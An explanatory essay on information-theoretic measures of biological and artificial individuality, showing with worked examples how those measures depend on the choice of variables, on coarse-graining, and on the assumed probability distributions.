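# How far information-based measures of individuality depend on the observer, the chosen variables and the data

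## What does it mean to find an individual by measuring information?

Information-based measures of individuality are statistical quantities that researchers use to try to decide which parts of a changing system form one individual, such as a cell, an ant colony or a machine, and which parts are its surroundings. People usually draw that line by a membrane, a skin, a shared genome or the ability to reproduce. An information measure can be calculated without any of these, from a record of how things change. It quantifies how well a candidate individual's present state predicts its next state, or how well a boundary separates inside from outside. Any quantity used for this purpose can be called a *boundary measure*.

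Biologists routinely count individuals but don't agree on what an individual is. Most use an everyday notion, as Bourrat observes in *A coarse-graining account of individuality* (2023), which does no harm until an explanation depends on it. The everyday notion fails in many cases. Most worker ants never reproduce, and in many species neither does the colony as a whole, yet the colony persists and adapts. A virus carries only a small part of the instructions for building its successor, and the rest come from its host. The human body holds about as many microbial cells as human ones. According to Quanta Magazine's *What Is an Individual?*, palaeontologists who study the soft-bodied animals of the Ediacaran period, more than half a billion years ago, still argue over where one fossil animal stops and the next begins.

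Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, try to find individuals without presupposing membranes, genes or replication. On their view, membranes may just be how particular systems hold together, so a definition based on membranes would miss anything that holds together differently. They imagine visitors to an exoplanet who have to pick out the living things from a quantitative survey, with little idea of what life there looks like. The visitors could look for persistence. In this theory, an individual is an aggregate that carries information about itself from its past into its future, and carrying forward close to the maximum possible amount is evidence of individuality.

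### The quantities

Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Labs, founded information theory in 1948 to study how well a signal survives a noisy line. Its basic quantity is entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable X:

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

The sum is over all the values x that X can take, and entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Varley (2023), in *Information Theory for Complex Systems Scientists*, compares a fair die with a loaded one that lands on 2 with probability 2/3 and on each other face with probability 1/15. The fair die has an entropy of 2.58 bits and the loaded one 1.69 bits, because a gambler who knows about the loading is surprised less often.

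Mutual information is the amount by which knowing a second variable reduces that uncertainty. It is given by I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), where H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Suppose a friend rolls the fair die and reveals only whether the result is odd. Three faces remain possible, and the entropy falls from 2.58 to 1.58 bits, so the hint provides 1 bit of information about the die. Mutual information is symmetric, so knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y by the same amount as knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X.

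Conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), is the mutual information between X and Y for someone who already knows Z. It can be smaller or larger than the unconditional mutual information. If X and Y are two reports of the same coin toss Z, they share 1 bit, but they share 0 bits once Z is known. If X and Y are two separate fair coins and Z records whether they match, the coins share 0 bits at first, but someone who knows Z can work out either coin from the other, so the conditional value is 1 bit. *A framework for the local information dynamics of distributed computation* (2008) calls the first effect *redundancy* and the second *synergy*.

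Transfer entropy builds on this notion. Schreiber introduced it in *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000) to measure how much the past of one process improves the prediction of another, beyond what the second process's own past supplies. In its simplest form, with a memory of one step, the transfer entropy from Y to X is the conditional mutual information I(Xₙ₊₁; Yₙ | Xₙ). *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) describes it as a nonlinear version of Granger causality, an older test that measures the gain in prediction accuracy, usually with linear models. Schreiber applied transfer entropy to the heart rate and breathing of a sleeping patient with sleep apnoea. Time-delayed mutual information was almost the same in both directions, but transfer entropy was larger from heart to breath over a considerable range of scales. He added that both signals might be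 responding to a common trigger outside the data.

The other notion is the Markov blanket, a term that the computer scientist Judea Pearl coined in 1988. A Markov blanket for a group of variables is a set of other variables that, once known, makes the group statistically independent of everything else. The outside then holds no further information about the inside, which is written I(inside; outside | blanket) = 0. This removal of dependence is called *screening*. The definition involves only probabilities, though it is natural to picture the blanket as a cell membrane.

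### System, environment and three measures

The 2020 formalism of Krakauer and colleagues starts from a set of measurements taken at regular steps n = 1, 2, 3, .... An investigator divides them into a system, with state Sₙ at step n, and an environment, with state Eₙ. Each part may influence both parts at the next step. A table of probabilities, φ, gives the chance of each next system state for every combination of present system and environment states, and a second table, ψ, does the same for the next environment state. Krakauer and colleagues treat these tables as communication channels in Shannon's sense, with the present states as input and the next state as output. Together with a distribution over starting states, the tables determine the probability of every possible history.

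The total predictability of the system's next state is then

I(Sₙ, Eₙ; Sₙ₊₁) = H(Sₙ₊₁) − H(Sₙ₊₁ | Sₙ, Eₙ)

How much of this belongs to the system, and how much to the environment? A standard identity, the chain rule, splits the information from two sources into what the first supplies alone and what the second adds to it. Since either source can come first, there are two splits:

I(Sₙ, Eₙ; Sₙ₊₁) = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ) + I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ | Sₙ)

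I(Sₙ, Eₙ; Sₙ₊₁) = I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ) + I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ)

Whichever source comes first is credited with any information that both could have supplied. Neither order is mathematically preferable, and Krakauer and colleagues keep both, which gives four terms. They use three of these as measures.

- **A\*** = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ), the organismal measure, credits the system with everything that its own present state predicts. Krakauer's examples in Quanta Magazine are humans, other mammals and birds.
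- **A** = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ), the colonial measure, counts only what the system's state adds for someone who already knows the environment. The examples here are ant colonies and spiderwebs, which the environment partly holds up.
- **nC** = I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ | Sₙ), the environmental measure, is what the environment adds to the system's own prediction. The letters stand for non-closure: at nC = 0 the system is "informationally closed". A tornado, which collapses without the right temperature and moisture, is the example of an individual that its surroundings drive.

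The third formula is the same as the one-step transfer entropy from environment to system. The environment can still affect a closed system, as long as the system's own state already predicts the effect.

### One bit, worked through

A single bit is the smallest system that can carry information forward. Suppose it starts at 0 or 1 with equal probability and keeps its value at each step with probability 0.9. An observer who has not seen its present state has 1 bit of uncertainty about the next one. For an observer who has seen it, the uncertainty, measured as entropy, is 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits. The difference, A\*, is 0.531 bits. A\* would be 0 if the bit changed with probability 0.5 at each step. It would reach its maximum of 1 bit if the bit never changed, but also if it changed at *every* step, since its next value would be perfectly predictable.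 A\* therefore measures how well the past determines the future, which is not quite the same as how constant the system is.

The other two measures need an environment. The table gives all three, in bits, for several one-bit systems, each with a one-bit environment.

| How the system gets its next state | A\* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its value, except for a random flip one time in ten; the environment is an unrelated coin | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0 |
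| Keeps its value, except when the environment is "on", which happens at random one time in ten | 0.531 | 1 | 0.469 |
| Becomes 1 if its own value and a freshly tossed environment coin differ, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Copies a freshly tossed environment coin | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copies an environment bit that itself keeps its value with probability 0.982 | 0.870 | 0 | 0.130 |

Someone who watched only the system could not tell the first two rows apart. They differ in whether the recorded variables include the cause of the flips. Including it nearly doubles A and leaves A\* unchanged. The third row is the exclusive-or of logic, where neither source predicts anything alone and the two together predict everything. A first version of the theory, which Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues circulated in 2014 under the same title, gives this as the standard case in which A exceeds A\*.

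The system in the last row has no memory and only copies its neighbour, but its A\* is the highest in the table because the neighbour changes slowly. Krakauer and colleagues met the same pattern in their worked example, a pair of two-valued units in which one parameter sets the influence of the system's previous state, another the influence of the environment, and a third their joint effect. When the environment changed as slowly as the one in the last row and the system followed it closely, they found high A\* and low A and nC. They interpret this as adaptation, in which the system has internalised a flow of information that used to come from outside. It would be just as natural to say that the system is only following its environment, which is the argument for a causal correction of A\*. When they increased the joint effect, organismal individuality declined except where the system's previous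 state had a strong influence, and colonial individuality appeared where both separate influences were weak, as in the third row.

To explain why the measures diverge, Krakauer and colleagues split the total predictability more finely, into four parts: one that only the system supplies, one that only the environment supplies, a shared part that either could supply alone, and a complementary part that only the two together supply. A\* is the system's own part plus the shared part, and A is the system's own part plus the complementary part. Specialists dispute how to compute the four parts, as Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge, but the dispute does not affect the difference A\* − A, because A\* and A can each be calculated without them. The difference is positive when the shared part is larger than the complementary part (0.870 in the last row) and negative when it is smaller (−1 for the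 exclusive-or).

The biological interpretation of these measures is less certain than their algebra. In the 2014 version, Krakauer and colleagues expected single organisms to score high on A, and colonies to score high on A\* − A. By 2020 they had associated A with colonies and A\* with organisms, although the formulas had not changed. A measures prediction, so concluding that a system with a high value of A is a colony requires a further argument.

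### Three proposals and an admission

Alongside these measures, Krakauer and colleagues propose that individuality comes in degrees, that it can arise at any level of organisation, from molecules to cultures, and that it can be nested, as organelles sit within cells and cells within bodies. On this view, a value of 0.531 bits places the bit on a scale without settling whether it is an individual. The number becomes useful when an investigator compares it with the numbers for other ways of dividing up the same world.

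Maxwell Ramstead, then a researcher at McGill University, objected to this generality in Quanta Magazine, arguing that a framework which fits any system equally well does not set organisms apart from hurricanes. He thought it did not explain how an individual maintains its own boundary. He was working on an alternative with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, whose free-energy principle describes living things as separated from their surroundings by a Markov blanket. Krakauer and colleagues see the two approaches as related, and both require someone to specify the variables first.

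The 2020 paper acknowledges that it does not discuss how to identify the best system and environment variables "in the first place". It also calls the time scale critical, because the necessary regularities are unlikely to appear over very short or very long intervals. It states the belief that few of these things can be known in advance, and that each will gain support from the procedure that finds the individual. The passage is almost word for word the same in the 2014 version. The 2020 version still leaves an optimal algorithm to future work. It offers the rule of thumb of enlarging the system for as long as the measure improves, but warns that A\* and A never fall as the system grows.

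Finding an individual by measuring information is circular, though perhaps not viciously so. An investigator must choose variables and a time scale before calculating the measure, so the measure cannot select these from scratch. It can only rank the candidates that the investigator supplies. If many different starting choices led to the same top-ranked candidate, that agreement would be real support of the kind Krakauer and colleagues hope for. The results would mostly reflect those choices if each one led to a different candidate.

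### What must be fixed before any number appears

Applying the theory requires fixing five inputs. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* (Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues, 2025) shows what this involves. It applies the theory to the Tangled Nature model, a simulated ecosystem in which species reproduce, mutate and affect one another's chances of reproducing, to find out whether groups of species behave as individuals.

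| Input | What it settles | The choice of Rajpal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | What the investigator records, and how finely | The number of living members of each of 1,024 possible species |
| Partition | Which variables are system and which are environment | A group of 1 to 15 species, against the summed population of all the others |
| Time step | How far apart the two compared moments lie | One generation: the average time it takes to kill as many organisms as are now alive |
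| Probability model | Which distribution over states the formulas use | The spread of outcomes across 10,000 runs with different starting conditions |
| Estimator | How a finite sample becomes an information value | A standard software package's method for normally distributed data |

Rajpal and colleagues made these choices with care and give reasons for several. For instance, they compare separate runs at the same generation because the balance of species drifts within any single run, so one long run has no stable distribution to estimate. But each choice had alternatives. They could have kept the other species separate instead of adding them into one total, which would have left more information in the environment to predict from. Bourrat counts 2ⁿ − 2 ways just to divide n variables into a system and an environment, which gives 1,022 partitions for ten variables.

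After measuring A\*, Rajpal and colleagues also chose to divide it by the number of species in the group, because larger groups have more variables, which biases the raw value. On this scale, groups of three to nine species scored higher than single species at low mutation rates, but single species scored highest at mutation rates of 0.042 and 0.045, close to the point where stable populations vanish. The researchers report that the other individuality measures also show the higher-order organisation. This is good evidence that the pattern does not depend on the choice of A\*, but not that it would hold with other variables or another time step.

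The probability model is the input readers most easily overlook, because it has no counterpart in ordinary talk about individuals. Whether a cell has a membrane does not depend on what else might have happened to it, but A\* has no value for a single state or pair of states. *Which Structures Carry Information?* (2024) points out that it needs the joint distribution of system and environment over time. *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, a study of simulated agents, concludes that the values of information measures of this family depend on how accurately the researcher has sampled the distributions and on the tasks the agents face, so they are not intrinsic properties of the agent.

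Renaming the two states of the bit "on" and "off", or "red" and "green", does not change any of the three measures, because the formulas use only the states' probabilities, not their names. In *Individuality from information and intervention*, Doubrovinski (2026) makes a comparison that he calls provisional, in which the 2020 measures stay the same under any relabelling of the states but depend on the choice of variables.

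## Does the answer depend on which variables are chosen?

Renaming the states of a bit is the simplest harmless change of description. The general rule covers any one-to-one relabelling within a part. If f gives each value of X its own new name, and g does the same for Y, then

I(f(X); g(Y)) = I(X; Y)

An investigator can record a temperature in Celsius or in Fahrenheit, and A\*, A and nC will be the same.

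The rule also permits changes that look more drastic. Suppose a system consists of two bits, a and b. Instead of recording a and b, an investigator could record a and whether a and b differ. Both records distinguish the same four states, so every measure keeps its value as long as both bits stay inside the system. The values can change when a new variable combines something from the system with something from the environment. Such a change can still be one-to-one for the system and environment together, but it is no longer one-to-one within each.

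### Mixing the parts

Suppose a world has two bits, x and y. Bit x starts at 0 or 1 with equal probability and never changes, while bit y takes a new random value at every step. A\* is therefore 1 bit for x, the maximum, and 0 for y, so by this measure x is a perfect individual and y is noise.

The variables u = x XOR y and v = y also describe the same world. XOR is the exclusive-or, so u is 1 if x and y differ and 0 if they are the same. The change of variables loses no information, since x = u XOR v.

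| x | y | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The next value of u depends on x and on the next value of y, which is a new coin toss. Whatever u is now, its next value is therefore equally likely to be 0 or 1, so A\* for u is 0. A\* for v is also 0, because v is the same variable as y. Neither u nor v is therefore a perfect individual.

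The mutual information between the present pair (u, v) and the next pair is 2 − 1 = 1 bit, the same as for x and y. The next pair has four equally likely values, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Someone who knows the present u and v can work out x, and only two of the four next states are compatible with that x, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains. The change of variables therefore preserves the total, but the information that was in x alone is now in the relation between u and v, and neither variable carries it separately. A and nC are also 0, whichever of the two variables is the system, because even someone who knows both u and v cannot predict the next u or the next v taken alone.

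Two correct descriptions of the same pair of coins can also give different results. Suppose a machine throws two coins every minute, and its maker has set it permanently to make them either match or differ. An investigator who records each coin separately will find two random sequences and no individual. An investigator who records one coin and whether the two match will find a bit that never changes.

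Whether u seems contrived depends on which variables an investigator is used to. To someone used to u and v, x would seem contrived, because it is the exclusive-or of u and v. The formalism provides a better reason to reject u and v. Krakauer and colleagues use separate probability tables for the next system state and the next environment state, which makes the two independent once the present is known. The variables x and y satisfy this condition, but u and v don't, because anyone who knows x can work out the next u from the next v. However, Krakauer and colleagues do not propose using this condition to choose variables. In the 2014 version they ask for measurements in "an appropriate coordinate frame", such as concentration, spatial position or firing rate, and leave it to the investigator to know which frame is appropriate.

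### Two bits and three candidates

Even that objection does not help if both bits persist. Let x and y each start at random and never change, and let z = x XOR y. Then z never changes either, and x, y and z each have an A\* of 1 bit. Any two of them describe the world completely, with a total of 2 bits. Any two also satisfy the independence condition, because the present state fully determines the next one. If the investigator takes any one of the three as the system and any other as the environment, A is 1 bit and nC is 0. The measures therefore give no reason to call x and y, rather than another pair, the real parts.

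In a world of n permanent bits, an investigator can form 2ⁿ − 1 variables by taking the exclusive-or of one or more of the bits, and each has an A\* of 1 bit. That gives 7 candidate variables for three bits and 1,023 for ten. The 1,022 partitions that Bourrat counts for ten variables are in addition to these candidates, because that count starts from ten variables already chosen.

Noise can break the tie. If x and y each flip with probability 0.1, independently of one another, each has an A\* of 0.531 bits. Then z changes whenever exactly one of them flips, which happens with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so its A\* is lower, at 0.320 bits. But if x and y always flip together, still with probability 0.1, z never changes and scores 1 bit, against 0.531 for the other two. The ranking depends on which variables the disturbances affect separately, which is a fact about the world rather than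 the investigator. A\* therefore provides some evidence about what the real parts are, but this evidence weakens as the noise decreases. It is also incomplete, because when x and y flip together, the pair x and z describes the system as well as the pair y and z.

Krakauer and colleagues compare their approach to viewing a scene in infrared, which can reveal patterns that are invisible in ordinary light. The comparison suits the world with one permanent bit, where a poor choice of variables hides a bit that exists. It suits the world with two permanent bits less well, because each choice of variables there reveals perfect individuals, but x, y and z cannot all be separate parts when any two of them determine the third.

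### Merging states

Coarse-graining is a many-to-one change of description: it replaces several detailed states by one broader state. Its effect on mutual information follows a simple rule, the data-processing inequality. For any functions f and g,

I(f(X); g(Y)) ≤ I(X; Y)

Merging states of the system can therefore lower A\* but never raise it. In the earlier world where x persists and y is random, the system made up of both bits has four states and an A\* of 1 bit. Merging the states that share the same x leaves A\* at 1 bit, while merging those that share the same y lowers it to 0.

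The *share* of the maximum can rise, though, which matters because Krakauer and colleagues take transmission close to the maximum as evidence of individuality. The pair carries forward 1 bit out of a possible 2, while x alone carries forward 1 bit out of 1. An investigator who goes by the share will therefore choose x, while one who goes by the amount has no reason to prefer it to the pair.

Conditional mutual information is less predictable, because merging states of the variable it conditions on can raise or lower it. In the colonial measure, A = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ), that variable is the environment. Merging all the environment's states into one removes the conditioning and turns A into A\*. This merger has opposite effects in two of the one-bit systems described earlier. If the system's next state is the exclusive-or of its own state and an environment coin, the merger reduces A from 1 to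 0. If the system copies a slowly changing environment bit, the merger raises A from 0 to 0.870. Partial mergers can have the same effects to a smaller degree.

For the environmental measure, nC = I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ | Sₙ), the positions are reversed. The environment is now one of the two variables that the formula compares, so merging its states can only lower nC or leave it unchanged. Merging the system's states can raise or lower nC. Consider a system of two bits and an environment of one bit that never changes. One bit of the system is a permanent copy of the environment bit, and the other switches at every step if the environment bit is 1. If both system bits are recorded, nC is 0 and the system is informationally closed, because it already contains a copy of the environment bit. If the investigator drops the copy and records only the switching bit, nC rises to 1 bit, and the closed system appears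 to depend entirely on its surroundings.

The 2014 version of the theory provides a check for missing variables. Krakauer and colleagues prove that if a system is informationally closed, its earlier states don't improve predictions made from its present state. For the switching bit, the previous state improves them a great deal, because the last two values together show whether the bit is switching. The investigator can therefore conclude that the record of the system is missing something, but not whether the missing variable belongs to the system or to its environment.

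Rajpal and colleagues made a merger of this kind when they added up all the species outside a group into one total, which represented the group's environment. They then used transfer entropy to compare the flow of information from environment to group with the flow from group to environment. For groups of six species, the flow into the group was larger at low mutation rates, and the two flows were almost equal near the rate at which stable populations vanish. Adding up the other species can only have reduced the flow into the group, which gives some reason to trust the finding that this flow was larger at low mutation rates. The merger could have either raised or lowered the flow out of the group, because the total population is both the variable being predicted and the one conditioned on. The near-equality may therefore depend on the merger.

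### Where an agent's values end

The same kind of dependence appears in research on agents that does not use mutual information. In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, chooses an action and receives a reward. Much of the theory is based on the optimal value function, Q\*, which gives the total reward to expect from taking a certain action in a certain state and acting as well as possible afterwards. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that Q\* depends on where the boundary between agent and environment is drawn. For example, programs that learn to play video games often shrink the screen image before a neural network processes it. If the shrinking counts as part of the environment, the states are shrunken images, and if it counts as part of the agent, they are full images. Q\* will generally differ between the two, even though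 the program behaves identically.

Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely states and a single action, which earns a reward of 1 in one state and 0 in the other. The learner can represent only one estimate, 0.5 for both states. If the two states count as distinct, Q\* is 1 and 0, and the estimate is wrong in both. If the learner's failure to distinguish them counts as part of the environment, there is one state with a random reward, Q\* is 0.5, and the estimate is exactly right. With unlimited data, a standard theorem guarantees an average reward of at least −0.5 in the first formulation and at least 0.5 in the second, even though the learner and its rewards are the same in both.

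The choice of variables can also change which actions are best. Suppose an agent's early choices determine the probability p, between 0.5 and 1, of a final reward of 1. Jiang replaces this chance of a reward with a visit to one of two rooms, reached with probabilities p and 1 − p, and a different button gives the reward in each room. An agent that can tell the rooms apart always presses the right button, so its early choices don't affect its reward and it can make them at random. An agent that cannot tell them apart should make p as large as possible. Demonstrations by the first agent can therefore be useless for training the second.

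The average reward of a *fixed* policy, from the usual starting conditions, does not depend on the boundary, since anyone can estimate it by running the policy many times. Jiang shows with constructed examples that Q\* and the optimal policy do depend on the boundary, which is enough to refute the idea that a problem has only one of each. The paper's theorems address other questions. One gives a performance guarantee for fitted Q-iteration, a standard learning algorithm, and neither its assumptions nor its result depends on the boundary. Another shows that no procedure can reliably determine, from a finite amount of ordinary data, whether the functions available to a learner include Q\*. If no state occurs twice in the data, a random reward looks the same as a fixed reward that differs from state to state.

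### Finding agents in a causal model

Jiang assumes that there is an agent somewhere. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) try to find agents by experiment. They define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

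Their procedure starts from a list of variables, each with a *mechanism*, the rule by which it responds to the others. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holds the rest fixed and records which other mechanisms respond. In their example, a mouse on ice goes left or right, and the cheese is usually on the right. If the experimenter moves the cheese to the left and lets the mouse learn, the mouse's rule for choosing a direction changes, which marks the direction as a decision. The mouse also adapts to how slippery the ice is, but it stops doing so if its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, which shows that its position is only a means to the goal of getting the cheese.

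Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure correctly identifies every decision, every goal and the agent to which each belongs, given the list of variables and five assumptions. One assumption is that agents respond optimally to every change, and another that the experimenter can change any mechanism at will. The theorem does not cover the choice of the list. In a short thought experiment, three people model the design of a thermometer with different variables, and the procedure gives each of them a different answer:

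| Variables in the model | Decision | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness of the reading | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness of the reading | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

One modeller treats the thermometer as an intermediate step, another as a decision and the third as a goal. Kenton and colleagues regard all three answers as reasonable, and conclude that "what is a decision or a utility node is frame-dependent", where a frame is a choice of variables and a utility node is a goal. The roles vary, but all three models still contain a decision-maker. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that all agency is relative to a frame, and draws from this work the stronger claim that one reasonable set of variables can reveal an agent where another reveals none. The thermometer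 example does not show this, and Kenton and colleagues say only that coarse-graining may affect whether the procedure discovers agents.

Kenton and colleagues give an example in which the *number* of agents depends on the variables chosen. Some learning programs have two components, a critic that estimates how much reward each action will bring and an actor that chooses actions using those estimates. The correct result is two agents with different goals if all the variables are included, but one agent pursuing reward if some are left out, which Kenton and colleagues also call an accurate description, only less detailed. The answer also depends on how far back in time the system is taken to extend. A thermostat on its own is not an agent, because it would not adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring,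 so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent.

Kenton and colleagues report several failures, including one in which a human and a robot share exactly the same goal and the procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent. The theorem excludes this case by assumption, and they treat it as an error to fix in later work. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects to relying on mechanism variables and on variables that stand for an agent's goals. It uses ordinary causal models instead and replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a continuous measure. This removes some of the choices, but someone must still decide which variables the causal model contains.

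Kenton and colleagues offer advice on choosing variables, but no algorithm. They say it should be clear how to measure and set each variable, and no value of one variable should rule out a value of another. This advice is sensible, but it does not settle the case of the two permanent bits. An experimenter who can flip x and y separately can also set x and z separately, because flipping y changes z but not x, and flipping both x and y changes x but not z.

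## Does the answer depend on the assumed probabilities?

Even when observers agree on the variables, the value of a boundary measure depends on the probabilities they assume. Information is a reduction in uncertainty, and the uncertainty about a variable depends on how probable its values are. Consider a bit that copies itself without error at every step. The copying rule stays the same, but A\* changes with the probabilities of 0 and 1. If they are equally likely, the bit's present value removes 1 bit of uncertainty about its next value, so A\* is 1 bit. If the bit is 0 with probability 0.99, there is little uncertainty to remove, and A\* is 0.081 bits. If it is certainly 0, A\* is 0.

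A rule therefore has no A\* until someone chooses a distribution over its states. Krakauer and colleagues allow any distribution over the starting states and don't say which one to use.

### One rule in different surroundings

Suppose the system is one bit, S, the environment is another, E, and the system's next state is S XOR E. The system then keeps its value when E is 0 and flips when E is 1. S is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the behaviour of E varies. The values are in bits.

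| Environment bit E | A\* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh fair coin at every step | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 at random one time in ten, otherwise 0 | 0.531 | 1 | 0.469 |
| Always 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Equal to S at this step | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top two rows show the same rule in different environments. They looked like different systems in the earlier table of one-bit systems, where they appeared as the exclusive-or and as the bit that flips when its environment is "on".

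When the environment is a fair coin, the system has the profile that Krakauer and colleagues associate with colonies, with A at its maximum and A\* at 0. As the coin becomes more biased, A\* rises and nC falls by the same amount. When the environment is constant, the system is informationally closed and has the highest possible organismal score. In the bottom row, S and E are each still equally likely to be 0 or 1, but they always match, so the next state is always 0 and there is nothing left to predict. The measures therefore depend on the joint distribution of system and environment, not only on their separate distributions.

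The adaptation that Krakauer and colleagues found in a slowly changing environment is another case. They compared slowly changing and random environments with the same settings for the system's rule, so the rise in A\* did not come from a change in how the system works.

A\* can describe a system well in its circumstances, so this dependence is not necessarily a fault. A fish keeps its organisation in water and loses it on land, and a bit that its surroundings flip at random loses its memory. But A\* is not a property of the system's rule, so a claim that something is an organismal individual is incomplete without the circumstances. The circumstances can also change how systems rank. A bit that flips by itself one time in ten has an A\* of 0.531 bits in any of these environments, so it ranks above S when E is a fair coin and below S when E is constant.

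### Choosing a distribution

*A Principled Infotheoretic ϕ-like Measure* (Griffith, 2014) compares three candidates for the distribution of a mechanism's present states: the recorded frequencies, a uniform distribution, and the "capacity" distribution, which maximizes the mutual information between the present and next states. Griffith concludes that each is the best choice for some causal questions. An investigator could also use the long-run distribution implied by the mechanism's rule, or an observer's beliefs.

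The choice of probabilities makes a large difference even for a simple switch. Suppose that at each step the switch turns on with probability 0.01 if it is off, and turns off with probability 0.1 if it is on. In the long run it is on one eleventh of the time.

| Distribution over the present state | Probability of "on" | A\* in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run frequencies | 0.091 | 0.323 |
| Beliefs of an observer who is 90% sure it is on | 0.9 | 0.269 |
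| Uniform | 0.5 | 0.719 |
| Capacity | 0.466 | 0.722 |

Recorded frequencies are suitable for measuring how much information a system carries forward in the conditions where people observed it. But they give rare states little weight, however reliably the system would preserve them. Griffith thinks it makes sense to exclude recorded frequencies from a measure of consciousness, because they ignore what the system would have done in other states.

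The *stationary distribution* is one that the rule leaves unchanged from one step to the next. For the switch, it is the long-run distribution in the table. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) equates the observed distribution with the stationary one for the dynamical systems it discusses. That is reasonable for a long record of a system that has settled down, but a short record of a switch that started "off" will contain too few "on" states.

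Uniform distributions are standard in research on causal emergence, the idea that a coarse description of a system can have stronger causal links than a detailed one. Its best-known measure, *effective information*, is computed by setting the system to each of its possible states equally often, applying the rule once, and taking the mutual information between the imposed state and the next one. *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (2023) describes it as an intervention-based version of the mutual information between successive states. It is therefore A\* with uniform inputs, but *Reconciling emergences* (2020) points out that the interpretation changes when the distribution comes from intervention rather than observation.

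*Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey, gives two reasons for assuming a uniform distribution over the states. The result then depends only on the transition probabilities, not on the data that happened to be collected. The uniform distribution also has the highest entropy, so it is the most reasonable choice for someone with no prior information about the states.

A drawback of assuming uniform inputs is that the result can depend on states the system never visits. In a two-node network that Griffith discusses, one node turns on only if both were on, and the other always turns off. With uniform inputs, the mutual information between successive states is 0.811 bits. But two of the four input states can never occur as outputs, and after two steps both nodes are off for good, so the mutual information under the long-run distribution is 0. An early version of integrated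 information theory, which tries to measure consciousness by how far a system is irreducible to its parts, also uses uniform inputs. Griffith keeps them for ease of comparison but says the choice needs a stronger justification.

A uniform distribution also depends on the list of states. Suppose an investigator splits the switch's "off" state into "off and warm" and "off and cold", which occur at random and have no effect on what happens next. A uniform distribution over the three states gives "on" a probability of one third instead of one half, and effective information falls from 0.719 to 0.679 bits. The value calculated from long-run frequencies is still 0.323 bits. Using uniform inputs therefore makes the result more dependent on how the states are defined, although it removes the dependence on the data.

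*Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) acknowledges critics' objections to the uniform distribution and accepts that a theory of causal emergence should not rely on it. The revised theory still recommends uniform inputs, but no longer needs them to detect emergence. The paper reports that the advantage of the coarser description is robust to the choice of distribution, and can appear even with the observed one. Boundary measures would also benefit from being tested under different distributions. If one candidate individual ranks above another under every reasonable distribution, that ranking is more trustworthy than the measured values themselves. The comparison between the rule S XOR E and the bit that flips by itself would fail this test, because their ranking depends on the distribution.

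*Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) describes information as an observer's reduction in uncertainty. On that view, the natural probabilities to use are the observer's beliefs. Two observers with different evidence can then correctly calculate different values for the same switch. Using beliefs helps in deciding which variable to monitor, but it works badly as a test of individuality, because an observer who looks at the switch becomes certain of its present state, and A\* for that observer drops to 0.

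### One long record or many short ones

An investigator can measure frequencies by following one system for a long time or by comparing many copies of it at one moment. The two methods agree if the process is stationary, meaning its probabilities don't change over time, and *ergodic*, meaning a single run eventually visits the states in the same proportions as a large collection of runs. The switch is ergodic. Whether it starts on or off, it ends up spending one eleventh of its time on.

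A bit that never changes is not ergodic. If half of a large collection of such bits are 0 and half are 1, A\* across the collection is 1 bit. But the record of any single bit contains only one value, so its entropy and A\* are both 0. A bit that flips with probability 0.001 at each step is ergodic, and a long enough record of it gives an A\* of 0.989 bits. As the bit becomes more stable, the value from a single long record approaches 1 bit, but it is 0 if the bit never changes.

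An individual's most persistent features may not vary at all during its life, in which case they have zero entropy in a record of that individual. This is awkward for a theory that looks for persistence. An animal's inherited genome, for example, would show almost no variation in a record of one animal but a great deal in a comparison of many. The investigator must then decide which animals to compare, and a collection drawn from one species will have less entropy than one drawn from all mammals.

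Drift causes the opposite error. Suppose a system's state is set by a new coin toss at every step, with a probability of 0.9 of being 1 in the first half of a record and 0.1 in the second half. For someone who knows the current bias, the present toss does not help to predict the next one. But if an investigator pools the whole record, 0 and 1 are equally common and successive values agree 82% of the time, so the pooled A\* is 0.320 bits even though the system has no memory. Rajpal and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing separate runs at the same generation. A simulation can provide the many runs this requires, but a real ecosystem has only one history.

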